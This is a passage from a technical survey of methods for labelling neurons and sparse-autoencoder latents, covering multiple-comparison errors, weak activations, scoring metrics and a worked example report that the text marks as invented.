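A longer list makes it more likely that the right concept is available, but also that a wrong one fits by accident. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unrelated images activate a neuron within some range, and each label on the list applies to ten images chosen at random. None of the labels has anything to do with the neuron, yet the best one will look quite good:

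| Labels on the list | Images that the best label typically shares with the range | IoU | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 4 of 10 | 0.07 | 8 |
| 20,000 | 5 of 10 | 0.09 | 10 |

In each row, the chance that at least one label does this well is between 60% and 70%. All three winning labels pass Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, and their lift would normally seem convincing. On 1,000 new images, the winning label and the range would share half an image on average, which is a lift of 1.

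*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a general problem. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "responses" to photographs of people, because the analysis tested many locations in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that when several explanations fit the data equally well, a larger set of possible explanations makes a false one more likely.

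Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate a limit on the error. For IoU, let *m* be the number of inputs that are in the range, in the concept or in both. With probability 1 − δ, no label on a list of *N* has a measured score that differs from its true score by more than

√(ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*m*))

With *m* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.04 for one label, 0.07 for 1,000 labels and 0.08 for 20,000. It rises to about 0.13 if the search can combine any three of the 20,000 concepts in a formula. Actual errors are usually smaller than these limits, but average IoU in the highest range is only 0.07 to 0.08, so the error can be as large as the score. The limit assumes independent inputs, so *m* should count images rather than neighbouring pixels.

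Some measures are less reliable for rare concepts. Detection accuracy depends only on inputs that contain the concept, and a concept with a base rate of 0.1% appears in about ten of 10,000 images. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, detection accuracy and AUROC were much less reliable for such a concept than IoU and activation coverage. Specific concepts added to a vocabulary will often be rare, so this problem affects open vocabularies more than short lists of common objects.

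The limit also assumes that the list was fixed before anyone looked at the results. Refining a list breaks this assumption, because the user chooses new concepts after seeing which images activate the neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that refinement is safe because the search will discard an added concept that fits worse than the existing ones, but the search will also keep one that fits better by coincidence. The higher IoU after adding *shop* is therefore encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence that the neuron responds to shops.

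Repeating the search on resampled data doesn't solve this problem. Yan and colleagues drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from a probing dataset and relabeled each neuron on every sample. A neuron's most common label appeared in an average of 79% of the samples for Network Dissection on ResNet-50, but only 28% on ConvNeXt. Resampling can expose unstable labels as doubtful, but a stable label can still be wrong, because every sample comes from the same images and may contain the same coincidence. Yan and colleagues' method for finding a set of likely labels also assumes that the right concept is in the vocabulary.

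New concepts should therefore be tested on images that weren't used to choose them. A researcher can refine the list on one half of the images, fix the label and the bounds of the range, and measure the overlap once on the other half. The overlap for an accidental match should then fall to about chance level. A match caused by a consistent segmentation error would still pass this test, because a model that marks tanks as arcade machines will do so in both halves. Someone therefore also has to check the masks by eye.

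## Weak activations of sparse autoencoder latents

If a layer spreads a concept over many neurons, no vocabulary can explain those neurons one at a time. A sparse autoencoder replaces the neurons with learned directions called latents. If each latent matched exactly one concept, it would be zero whenever that concept was absent, and its label would fit its whole activation range. Real latents come closer to this than neurons do, but their labels still fit strong activations much better than weak ones.

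### How a sparse autoencoder produces latents

An encoder takes the layer's activations, a list of numbers *x*, and computes one activation for each latent *i*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

A decoder then rebuilds the list by multiplying each latent's direction *d*ᵢ by its activation and adding up the results, along with a constant *b*₀:

*x̂* = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

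‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the latents' activations, so training tends to result in few active latents for each input. The penalty includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

The penalty should remove many weak activations. Suppose *d*ᵢ has length 1, the other latents are fixed, and an activation of *a* would minimize the reconstruction error alone. The part of the loss that depends on this latent is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is below λ/2. With λ = 2, an activation of 5 shrinks to 4 and one of 0.8 becomes 0. But the penalty depends only on the activation's size, so it removes weak activations caused by the right concept as readily as those caused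 by interference, and it keeps any interference that is large enough.

A common alternative, the Top-K autoencoder, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations for each input. This can also create weak activations. If only ten features matter for a token and *k* is 32, the other 22 activations can come from latents that reduce the remaining error only slightly.

A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and its activation grows with distance from that boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that one such latent can separate a concept from all other inputs only if a flat boundary can. If other concepts surround the target, any latent that covers the target also covers some of them, and those furthest from the boundary activate it more strongly than the target does. A label based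 on the top examples would then name the wrong concept. Combining several latents solves this in some cases, but the paper concludes that a wider autoencoder does not always solve it.

### Specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence on weak activations comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes three autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 latents in each were active on a given token.

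They examined four latents with straightforward labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations of each latent by how well the label fitted the text:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole text |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or not related to anything near the active tokens |
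| 2 | It is loosely related to the active tokens, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the active text |

The strongest activations all fitted their labels well, and the scores fell as activations weakened. The bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The transit latent was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

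Templeton and colleagues suggest five possible reasons. Activation strength could represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The autoencoder could have failed to separate the features cleanly, or the model itself could suffer from interference. The label could also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations.

The distribution of scores can help narrow this down. If weak activations came from related ideas, most should score at least 1, because even a vague relation receives that score. Many scores of 0 would point to interference, a poorly separated latent or a wrong label, unless the rating model often misses real connections.

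### The dispute over weak activations

Templeton and colleagues say they are "not too concerned" about low specificity at very weak activations, which they don't expect to be especially meaningful. They had found that rounding small activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. They also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

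*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the labels describe a small minority of activations. Its author estimates from the published graph that the bridge label fits less than 10% of the latent's activations, and that the median activation scores 0. The post adds that an operator who shut down an AI system whenever its *code error* latent was active would get too many false alarms, and that a higher threshold would miss real errors.

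In the replies, a colleague of the author agreed that labels shouldn't rest on the top examples alone, but suggested weighting each activation by its size, because removing a weak activation harms the model's predictions less than removing a strong one. The colleague also warned that other computations may still depend on weak activations.

Both sides can be right about the same latent. Suppose a tenth of its activations have a strength of 8 and fit the label, and the rest have a strength of 1 and don't:

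| Measure | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|
| Number of activations | 10% |
| Sum of activations | 47% |
| Sum of squared activations | 88% |

The first row matters to someone who treats any activation as an alarm. The last row is more relevant to reconstruction, because removing an activation of size *f* adds roughly *f*² to the squared error. Rounding weak activations to zero can therefore add little error, even if most activations are weak.

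A small reconstruction error still doesn't prove a small effect on the output. Weak activations can have more effect in total than strong ones, even if each strong activation has more effect individually. For ResNet-50's neurons, the weaker half of images had more total effect than the top 0.2%. Specificity ratings don't measure total effect, so Templeton and colleagues' argument justifies using the label for strong activations, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rest. In the example above, the label should include a threshold, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge, at activations above 5".

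### Scoring labels by activation decile

Four latents with simple labels can't show how common the problem is. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published an automated method that tests a label separately at each level of activation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a later version:

1. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record each latent's nonzero activations.
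2. A language model sees 40 short texts that activate the latent and writes a label.
3. They divide the activations into deciles, ten groups of equal size from weakest to strongest, and draw ten new texts from each. They add 100 texts that don't activate the latent.
4. A language model uses the label to predict which texts activate the latent (detection), or whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it (fuzzing).

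In tests on more than 500 latents, the accuracy of labels on activating texts fell towards the weakest decile. It fell faster for labels based only on the strongest examples than for labels based on the whole activation range, so part of the drop comes from how researchers choose examples. But labels based on the whole range are worse at ruling out texts that don't activate the latent, and can become too broad to mean much. EleutherAI's earlier results showed that weak activations fit their labels less well when the autoencoder has fewer latents.

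Latents still scored much higher than neurons when the examples came from all ten deciles. Neurons improved when Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active ones on each token, but they still scored lower than latents. Having fewer weak activations therefore explains at most part of the latents' advantage.

Detection and fuzzing check only whether a latent is active, so they can miss a label's errors about how strongly it activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tested this with 80 synthetic latents, each given a correct label and one that swapped the causes of high and medium activations. With yes-or-no scoring, the correct label scored higher for at most 22 of the 80 latents. When the judge instead had to rank a low, a medium and a high activation, the correct label scored higher for all 80.

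Some latents have a clear meaning only in their effect on the output. EleutherAI describes one active on unrelated function words and punctuation that makes *she* and *her* more likely as the next word. Paulo and colleagues found that latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more interpretable effects than the others. A latent's activations may therefore be meaningful even if its inputs have nothing obvious in common.

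### Intruder detection

A low decile score can mean either that the texts have nothing in common or that the label misses what they share. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, distinguish these cases with a test that doesn't use the label. A judge sees five texts, four that activate a latent and one "intruder" that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. The four activating texts all come from the same decile. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

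The researchers themselves judged 56 latents from SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, although it tended to rate the latents as less interpretable.

Language-model judges were up to 20% more accurate in the top decile than in the bottom decile, where they still did clearly better than chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% in the low deciles. Many weak activations therefore share a pattern, which is evidence against treating them all as noise. However, this doesn't show that the network uses the pattern, just as finding patterns in BERT's random directions didn't show that BERT used them.

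Paulo and Belrose then used five texts that all activated the latent, with the intruder coming from a different decile than the other four. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, accuracy would be near chance, which is 20%. When four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. When most of the texts came from a low decile, it did no better than chance, and its accuracy fell to about 13% when the intruder came from a high decile.

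This asymmetry makes sense if strongly activating texts are much alike and weakly activating ones are varied. The judge can then spot a weak text among strong ones, but a strong text doesn't stand out among weak ones that already differ from each other, and the judge may reject one of the odder weak texts instead. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

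### How the cut-off changes the count

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used intruder detection to test 141 rarely active latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. In each trial, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to pick the odd one out of five short stretches of amino acids from proteins. The median latent had 42 trials.

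By a binomial test, 61 of the latents (43%) scored significantly better than chance, but only 17 (12%) reached an accuracy of 0.5, the threshold that Jedryszek and Crook use for all their results. With 42 trials, a latent needs 14 correct answers to pass the test and 21 to reach the threshold. At most about seven of the 61 should have passed by chance, so most of the 44 that passed the test but missed the threshold probably have a real but faint pattern. Whether they count as interpretable depends on whether a latent needs only some pattern or one that a judge can usually recognise.

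The pattern may also be simpler than the labels suggest. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for the judge, and 16 of the 17 latents also passed under this rule.

Seven of the 17 latents are strongly active on an amino acid in some contexts and weakly active on many of its other occurrences, so naming the amino acid describes much of their range. The other ten are strongly active on an amino acid only in particular contexts, and their weaker activations aren't specific to it. These ten include all five latents that match functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc, so the most scientifically interesting labels are among the labels that describe weak activations least well.

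### Separation between concepts

Intruder detection can't show how well a latent's activation values distinguish one concept from another. Fereidouni and colleagues measured this in Gemma-2-2B with their 0-to-1 score for how well activation distributions separate. The 2025 version of their paper, which gives lower scores for neurons on some datasets than the 2026 version, compares the last layer's neurons with two autoencoders:

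| Texts | Neurons | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| AG News | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotions | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| DBPedia | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| SST2 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Latents separate the classes better than neurons do on every dataset, but often not well. On IMDB, latents score 0.39 and neurons score 0.26. If the activations for each class were normally distributed, the class means would be about one standard deviation apart for latents and 0.6 for neurons. The two distributions for latents would share more than 60% of their area.

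Part of the gain may come from latents that are rarely active. A latent scores 1 if all its activations belong to a single class, which always happens if it is active on only one text. Shuffling the class labels would show how much this raises the average score.

Greater sparsity doesn't always help either. On SST2, reducing the average number of active latents from 116 to 55 lowered the score by 18%, which suggests that the weak activations a stricter limit removes are not only noise.

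### Where the unexplained activity goes

One way to eliminate weak activations is to force every latent to be either 0 or 1, as Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, working mainly with transcoders. They hoped to remove the kind of pattern found in one ordinary latent, whose top seven deciles were mostly documentation inside Python code, while its lower activations came from all kinds of text.

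With each latent counted equally, the binary versions scored at least as well as the ordinary ones on fuzzing, though their reconstructions were worse. They also had more latents that were active extremely often and hard to interpret. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent was active on over half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent exceeded 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted latents by how often they were active, the ordinary versions scored slightly higher.

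They suggest that the information in weak activations had moved into these frequent latents, and that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove. Alternatively, the frequent latents may help represent strength, which a single binary latent can't do. Either way, the average score improved partly because the uninterpretable activity was concentrated in a few latents, which count for little in an unweighted average.

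*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) found a similar weakness in ordinary autoencoders. It ranks latents by dominance, their average share of all the activation on an input. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the judge put low, middling and high activations in exactly the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it persisted among latents matched by how often they were active. Two Top-K designs had the largest difference, five to six percentage points, and two other designs showed no significant difference.

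This is consistent with the finding that strong activations fit their labels best, because that finding is about activations of the same latent, whereas dominance is about how latents compare with one another. A latent can have a clear meaning at its strongest activations, while much of its total activation still comes from contexts that the label doesn't cover.

Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, so the latents miss up to 35% of it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but in the largest autoencoder the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. The model may represent the others through combinations of latents, or in activity that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

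Explaining latents instead of neurons reduces the problem, probably most for weaker activations, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons did worse than transcoder features only when the comparison included weaker activations. But a latent's label is still least reliable for its weak activations, and many of its activations are weak.

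## How to test a label and what to report when none passes

The search returns a best label for every activation range, whether researchers are labeling neurons or latents, so they need a test that can reject that label. They also need something to report for ranges where every label fails.

### Scores that detect a bad label

A score is useful only if it falls when the label gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this for 18 scores using their NeuronEval framework, which reduces any evaluation to two lists covering the same inputs and a formula that computes the score from them. One list contains the neuron's activations, and the other shows where the label applies.

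They start from the best label for a neuron and damage it in two ways:

- Missing labels: they delete half of the label's marks at random, which makes the label too narrow.
- Extra labels: they mark random inputs until the label has twice as many marks, which makes it too broad.

A score passes if each change lowers it by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. It has to pass on both real neurons, from eight vision and language settings, and simulated neurons that match their labels perfectly. A separate experiment measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in a network's output layer.

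The table shows ten of the 18 scores. The two middle columns give the share of real neurons whose score fell, and the last column gives the ranking result, where 1 is perfect.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes? | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes | 0.81 |
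| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes | 0.81 |
| Activation coverage | 99% | 0% | no | 0.67 |
| Detection accuracy | 46% | 100% | no | 0.80 |
| AUC, predicting activity from the label | 95% | 59% | no | 0.77 |
| AUC, predicting the label from activity | 53% | 100% | no | 0.76 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | no | 0.66 |

Of the 18 scores, only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU clearly pass. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first, so a neuron's average activation affects it. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

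Researchers measure activation coverage when they show people a neuron's strongest examples and ask whether the label fits. Coverage doesn't fall when a label also applies to other inputs, so it can't distinguish *pet* from *animal* in the earlier example of a neuron that is active on pets. IoU can distinguish them, because it is 1 for *pet* and 0.5 for *animal*. For *dog*, it is 0.67.

Most of the other failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in ten of 10,000 images, and the neuron is active on exactly those ten. If five of them lose their marks, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. But the AUC for predicting the label from the activation drops only to 0.99975, because those five are a tiny fraction of the 9,995 unmarked images.

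Top-and-random sampling, which OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons, fails for a similar reason. Oikarinen and colleagues' version takes 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. If the wrongly added marks cover 1% of inputs, the random 25 will include at least one of them only 22% of the time, so the test usually can't detect that the label is too broad.

Both checks start from a label that fits, so they don't show how a score behaves when none does. In a range that holds 30% of positions, an unrelated colour that covers 20% of positions has an expected IoU of 0.14, and doubling its area with randomly chosen positions raises this to 0.21. Extra labels therefore raise IoU in the same ranges where default labels are common. The correlation between the range's mask and the label's mask doesn't have this problem, because its expected value is zero for any unrelated label, however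 common.

### Statistical significance

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) test labels against chance in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. Their method, INVERT, looks for the formula with the highest AUC (also called AUROC) for separating images that have the concept from images that don't. The Mann–Whitney U test then gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an AUC at least this far from 0.5. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

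A label can have a small p-value and still describe the neuron poorly, because with enough images even a tiny difference is significant. If a label applies to 5,000 of 50,000 images, an AUC of 0.509 is significant at the 5% level, although the label is barely better than chance at predicting which images activate the neuron more. If the label applies to only 50 of those images, the AUC has to reach about 0.58 to be significant.

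The test also assumes that someone chose the label in advance, but INVERT picks the best of many. Bykov and colleagues use 1,473 labels, made up of ImageNet classes and broader categories. Even if none of them matched, about 74 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of labels corrects for this, and a label with 50 images would then need an AUC of about 0.67 to pass. Their examples, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.99, would pass easily. The correction matters most for ranges where even the best label is weak.

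AUC also favours narrow labels, as the missing-labels test suggests. For one ResNet18 neuron, INVERT returned *recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck*, which covers 0.3% of images and has an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required labels to cover at least 1% of images, INVERT returned *public transport* or *motor vehicle*, excluding cars, with an AUC of 0.82. Both labels score far above chance, so a significance test can't show which one describes the neuron better.

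### Human ratings across the whole range

Human ratings can cover weaker activations too, but they are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that having people check 50,000 images for one label costs about $600. To reduce the cost, the paper uses SigLIP, an image–text model, to estimate which images the label applies to. It then shows raters mostly the images that should contribute most to the correlation between label and activation, and weights their answers to correct for this selection.

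The other difficulty is rater error, which *Beyond Top Activations* estimates at 23%. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of 10,000 images and three people rate each one. A majority vote would correctly mark about 430 images and wrongly mark about 1,280, so three quarters of the marked images wouldn't contain the concept. Instead of using a majority vote, the paper calculates the probability that the concept is present, given the votes and how common the concept is likely to be. In this example, the probability is 66% if all three raters vote in favour and 15% if two do.

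Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of a study comparing five labelling methods from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study tested 100 neurons each from ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with 180 images per neuron. Oikarinen and Weng's method, Linear Explanations, had the highest average correlation, at only about 0.2. Newer methods that use large language models to describe the top images did no better than simpler ones, partly because their labels were too specific.

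The lead of Linear Explanations may be somewhat inflated because SigLIP helped choose its labels and also helped select the images and interpret the votes. The low scores are harder to dismiss. A correlation of 0.2 means a label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation, so researchers who test labels across the whole activation range will often find no good one.

### Reporting a range without changing the search

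The simplest choice when no label passes is to publish the best one anyway, with its score. This preserves what the search found and lets readers judge the score. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest returning several formulas with nearly equal scores, which would show how arbitrary the winner is. Yan and colleagues do something similar with their 100 resampled searches, keeping the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the results.

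But people may repeat a label without its score. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled *lung opacity* that actually responds to a hospital's markings. Such a label could mislead a doctor. Their guarantee that a set of labels contains the right one is also weak when scores are close. With 1,000 labels and 1,000 relevant images, their bound ensures that a single search finds the right label 95% of the time only if that label leads by about 0.15 in IoU. Average IoU is below 0.1 even in the highest activation range of real neurons, so few labels could have such a lead.

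A safer choice is to explain only the top range and include its lower limit in the label, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example. Readers can then see where the evidence stops, but most of the neuron remains unexplained. Two neurons with the same top label may also respond to different things at lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng also cite studies from 2023 showing that labels based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate.

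Researchers can also mark the range as unspecialized. This prevents readers from mistaking *Black OR Blue OR Grey* for a discovery, but they may conclude that the neuron represents nothing in that range. La Rosa and Gilpin say that a search may find no good formula because the range is unspecialized or because the search was too limited. Researchers should therefore report which concepts and formula lengths the search covered, and that it found nothing better than a default label.

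Adding more scores doesn't necessarily make this verdict safer. La Rosa and colleagues recommend looking at several together, including these three:

| Score | Lowest range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|
| Sample coverage: images with the label where the label overlaps activity in the range | 96% | 53% |
| Explanation coverage: images with activity in the range where the label overlaps it | 99% | 21% |
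| Label masking: similarity of the activations after hiding everything except the label | 0.64 | 0.58 |

These are averages for ResNet18, where 93% of the lowest ranges have default labels, yet the lowest range scores higher on all three. Common colours appear in nearly every image, so they almost always overlap some weak activity, and hiding everything else leaves much of the image visible. La Rosa and colleagues discovered default labels when they investigated the nearly perfect coverage. Someone without an untrained network for comparison could easily mistake the same numbers for evidence of a strong match.

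### Fitting a weighted sum to the whole range

Linear Explanations avoids dividing the range at all. It describes a neuron as a sum of concepts, each with a weight:

predicted activation = *w*₁ × P(concept 1) + *w*₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Each P is the probability that the concept is present in the image. Oikarinen and Weng find the concepts and weights in four steps:

1. They record the neuron's average activation on each image. Existing annotations or SigLIP provide the probability of each concept.
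2. They divide the images into 70% for fitting, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test.
3. They fit weights for all the concepts at once, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
4. They build a short explanation one concept at a time. At each step they try the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and add the one that improves the prediction most. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if the improvement becomes too small.

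A weighted sum of concepts can represent concepts that activate a neuron at different strengths. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. Its explanation begins 2.78 × *snowmobile* + 2.60 × *ski* + 1.97 × *sled*. If *dog* had a weight of 1, the formula would predict an activation of 1 for a dog and 2.6 for a skier, without needing a boundary between them. Neuron 140 responds to birds across its activation range, but to different kinds at different strengths.

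Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations by using them to predict activations on new images. A different SigLIP model estimated which concepts were present. The results for ResNet-50's late neurons were:

| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear Explanations, annotated concepts | 0.29 | 0.043 |
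| Linear Explanations, SigLIP concepts | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Most of the gain comes from using several concepts, but fitting the whole range helps a little even with one. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a similar test on the same layer, in which a version of Linear Explanations limited to one concept scored 0.24 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.19.

The best explanations account for only about 14% of the variation. An ablation score of 0.073 means that replacing the neuron's activations with the predictions disturbs the network's loss about 93% as much as replacing them with their average. The predictions therefore capture very little of the neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

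Researchers should also report the prediction error for each range, because a single correlation doesn't show where the prediction fails. The formula might predict strong activations well and be useless near zero. Weighted sums are probably easier to understand than five separate formulas with up to 15 concepts in total, as Oikarinen and Weng argue, but separate formulas make it easier to see which range has no label.

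### Adding concepts or changing the unit

If the vocabulary seems too small, researchers can extend it. Bykov and colleagues did this for a ResNet18 neuron that INVERT had labelled *African chameleon*. They added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the label changed to *Chinese text*, with an AUC of 0.99. This neuron has one of the three largest weights for the class *carton*. On a photograph of a box with a watermark, an attribution method traced the neuron's activity to the watermark alone. The network therefore uses watermarks as a shortcut to recognise cartons, which the original label did not reveal.

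This is stronger evidence than a match from a very long list. Researchers already knew that ImageNet networks can depend on Chinese watermarks, so Bykov and colleagues added only two labels, which made a chance match unlikely. The Latin watermarks also served as a comparison, because a neuron that responded to any overlaid text would have matched both labels. Even so, an AUC of 0.99 means about 500 of the other 50,050 images activate the neuron more than a typical image with a Chinese watermark. Some of these may have Chinese watermarks that nobody annotated.

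Without such a hypothesis, researchers can look for new concepts in the images that a label leaves unexplained, as La Rosa and Gilpin do, but they then need to test the new label on other images.

Researchers can also replace neurons with sparse autoencoder latents or other learned directions, which often match concepts better, though Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that there have been few direct human comparisons of the two. A good label for a latent also doesn't explain the original neuron. Someone who wants to predict the effect of removing that neuron still needs to know about its weak activations.

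### Matching tests to causes

The right choice depends on why the range has no label. The table shows the results to expect, typically, from each cause. "Noise" here includes variation that later layers don't use and interference from other features.

| Test | Noise | Several concepts | Distributed code | Encoded absence | Vocabulary gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained control | Same default label | Same default label if there are many concepts | Same default label | Often the same default label | Same default label or a loose match |
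| Replication on new data | No label beats chance | Each concept stays more common than its base rate | No label beats chance | The inhibiting concept may stay more common than its base rate | A loose match may persist |
| Clustering of examples | No stable groups | Several stable groups | Usually no stable groups | Perhaps a group with the inhibiting concept | One stable group |
| Ablation of the range | No effect, or small scattered errors | Errors on several kinds of input | Errors on a concept that the neuron doesn't match alone | Errors where the inhibiting concept is present | Errors on one kind of input |
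| Joint decoding | Little gain, or information the network doesn't use | The neuron alone partly predicts each concept | The neuron helps mainly alongside others | The neuron alone partly predicts the concept by being less active | The neuron alone predicts the concept once someone has marked it |
| Minimization | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | The inhibiting concept | No consistent pattern |
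| New concepts | No gain on new images | No gain if the list already has the concepts | No gain | No gain if the list already has the concept | A better score on new images |

The untrained control can show that a label is a default, but it can't identify the cause, because all five causes can produce the same default label. Replication and clustering are more informative, since several stable groups suggest several concepts and one stable group suggests a gap in the vocabulary. But several groups may instead share a broader concept that has no name, as with the detector of vertical rails, so researchers should also write a description that covers every group and test it on other kinds of objects.

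The first three tests give similar results for noise and for a distributed code, so researchers need ablation and joint decoding to tell them apart. Joint decoding is more reliable, because other neurons can carry the same information and hide the effect of ablation. It points to a distributed code if the decoder improves when it can use the neuron's activations, but not after researchers shuffle those activations among inputs with the same value of the concept.

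An encoded absence can also look like noise because the ReLU turns inhibition into zero, and masking an activation that is already zero changes nothing. Researchers should look at the sum before the ReLU, or replace the low activation with the neuron's average. Minimization will nearly always find inputs that lower the activation, as Hesse and colleagues' patches did, so its results are evidence of a learned absence only if the same concept also lowers the activation on new images.

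Ablation results also need the matched random control described earlier. In Haider and colleagues' experiments, erasing one concept's range often damaged others too, so errors on several kinds of input could mean that the range contains several concepts or that removing so much activity harms the network. More than one cause can also apply to the same range. For example, a weak range could contain two recognisable concepts and a lot of interference.

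### A sample report

The following report for one neuron is a proposal that combines methods from the sources above. The neuron and all the numbers are invented.

- Neuron: number 212 in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes.
- Search: 1,197 concepts and formulas of up to three concepts, on 10,000 images.
- Test: 10,000 other images, with the labels and range limits fixed in advance.
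- Pass mark: a correlation of more than 0.03 between range and label on the test images. This was the highest value from 100 searches in which the researchers had shuffled whole activation maps among the images.

| Activation range | Share of positions | Label | Activation coverage | Lift | Correlation | IoU | Predictions changed by masking (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.0 | 1% | *tower* | 0.35 | 70 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 5.0% (1.1%) |
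| 1.2 to 4.0 | 14% | *building OR house* | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 4.2% (2.4%) |
| Above 0, up to 1.2 | 40% | None found; default label *black OR grey OR blue* | 0.56 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 3.4% (1.5%) |
| Exactly 0 | 45% | Not searched | – | – | – | – | – |

All scores come from the test images. The control masks an equal number of randomly chosen activations of similar size in the same layer.

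- Weak range: clustering found no groups that reappeared in the test images. Most of the predictions that changed were for indoor scenes. A decoder using 50 other neurons recognised these scenes with 81% accuracy, which rose to 84% when it could also use this neuron's weak activations. The gain disappeared after shuffling. The neuron alone was at chance.
- Zeros: before the ReLU, the lowest sums came from forests. Pasting a forest patch into new images of towers lowered the neuron's average activation from 5.1 to 2.0, compared with 4.7 for a random patch.
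- Interpretation: the neuron detects towers at high activations and buildings, less reliably, at medium ones. Forests inhibit it. The weak range has no label but probably contributes to a distributed code for indoor scenes.

The weak range's label is no better than chance by lift and correlation, even though its IoU is the highest, slightly above that of *tower*. The masking result shows why the range still shouldn't be reported as noise. *Building OR house* is only a partial explanation of the middle range, because 70% of the activations there fall outside the label. Anyone who later extends the concept list can repeat the search for the middle and weak ranges with the same limits and compare the results on new images.
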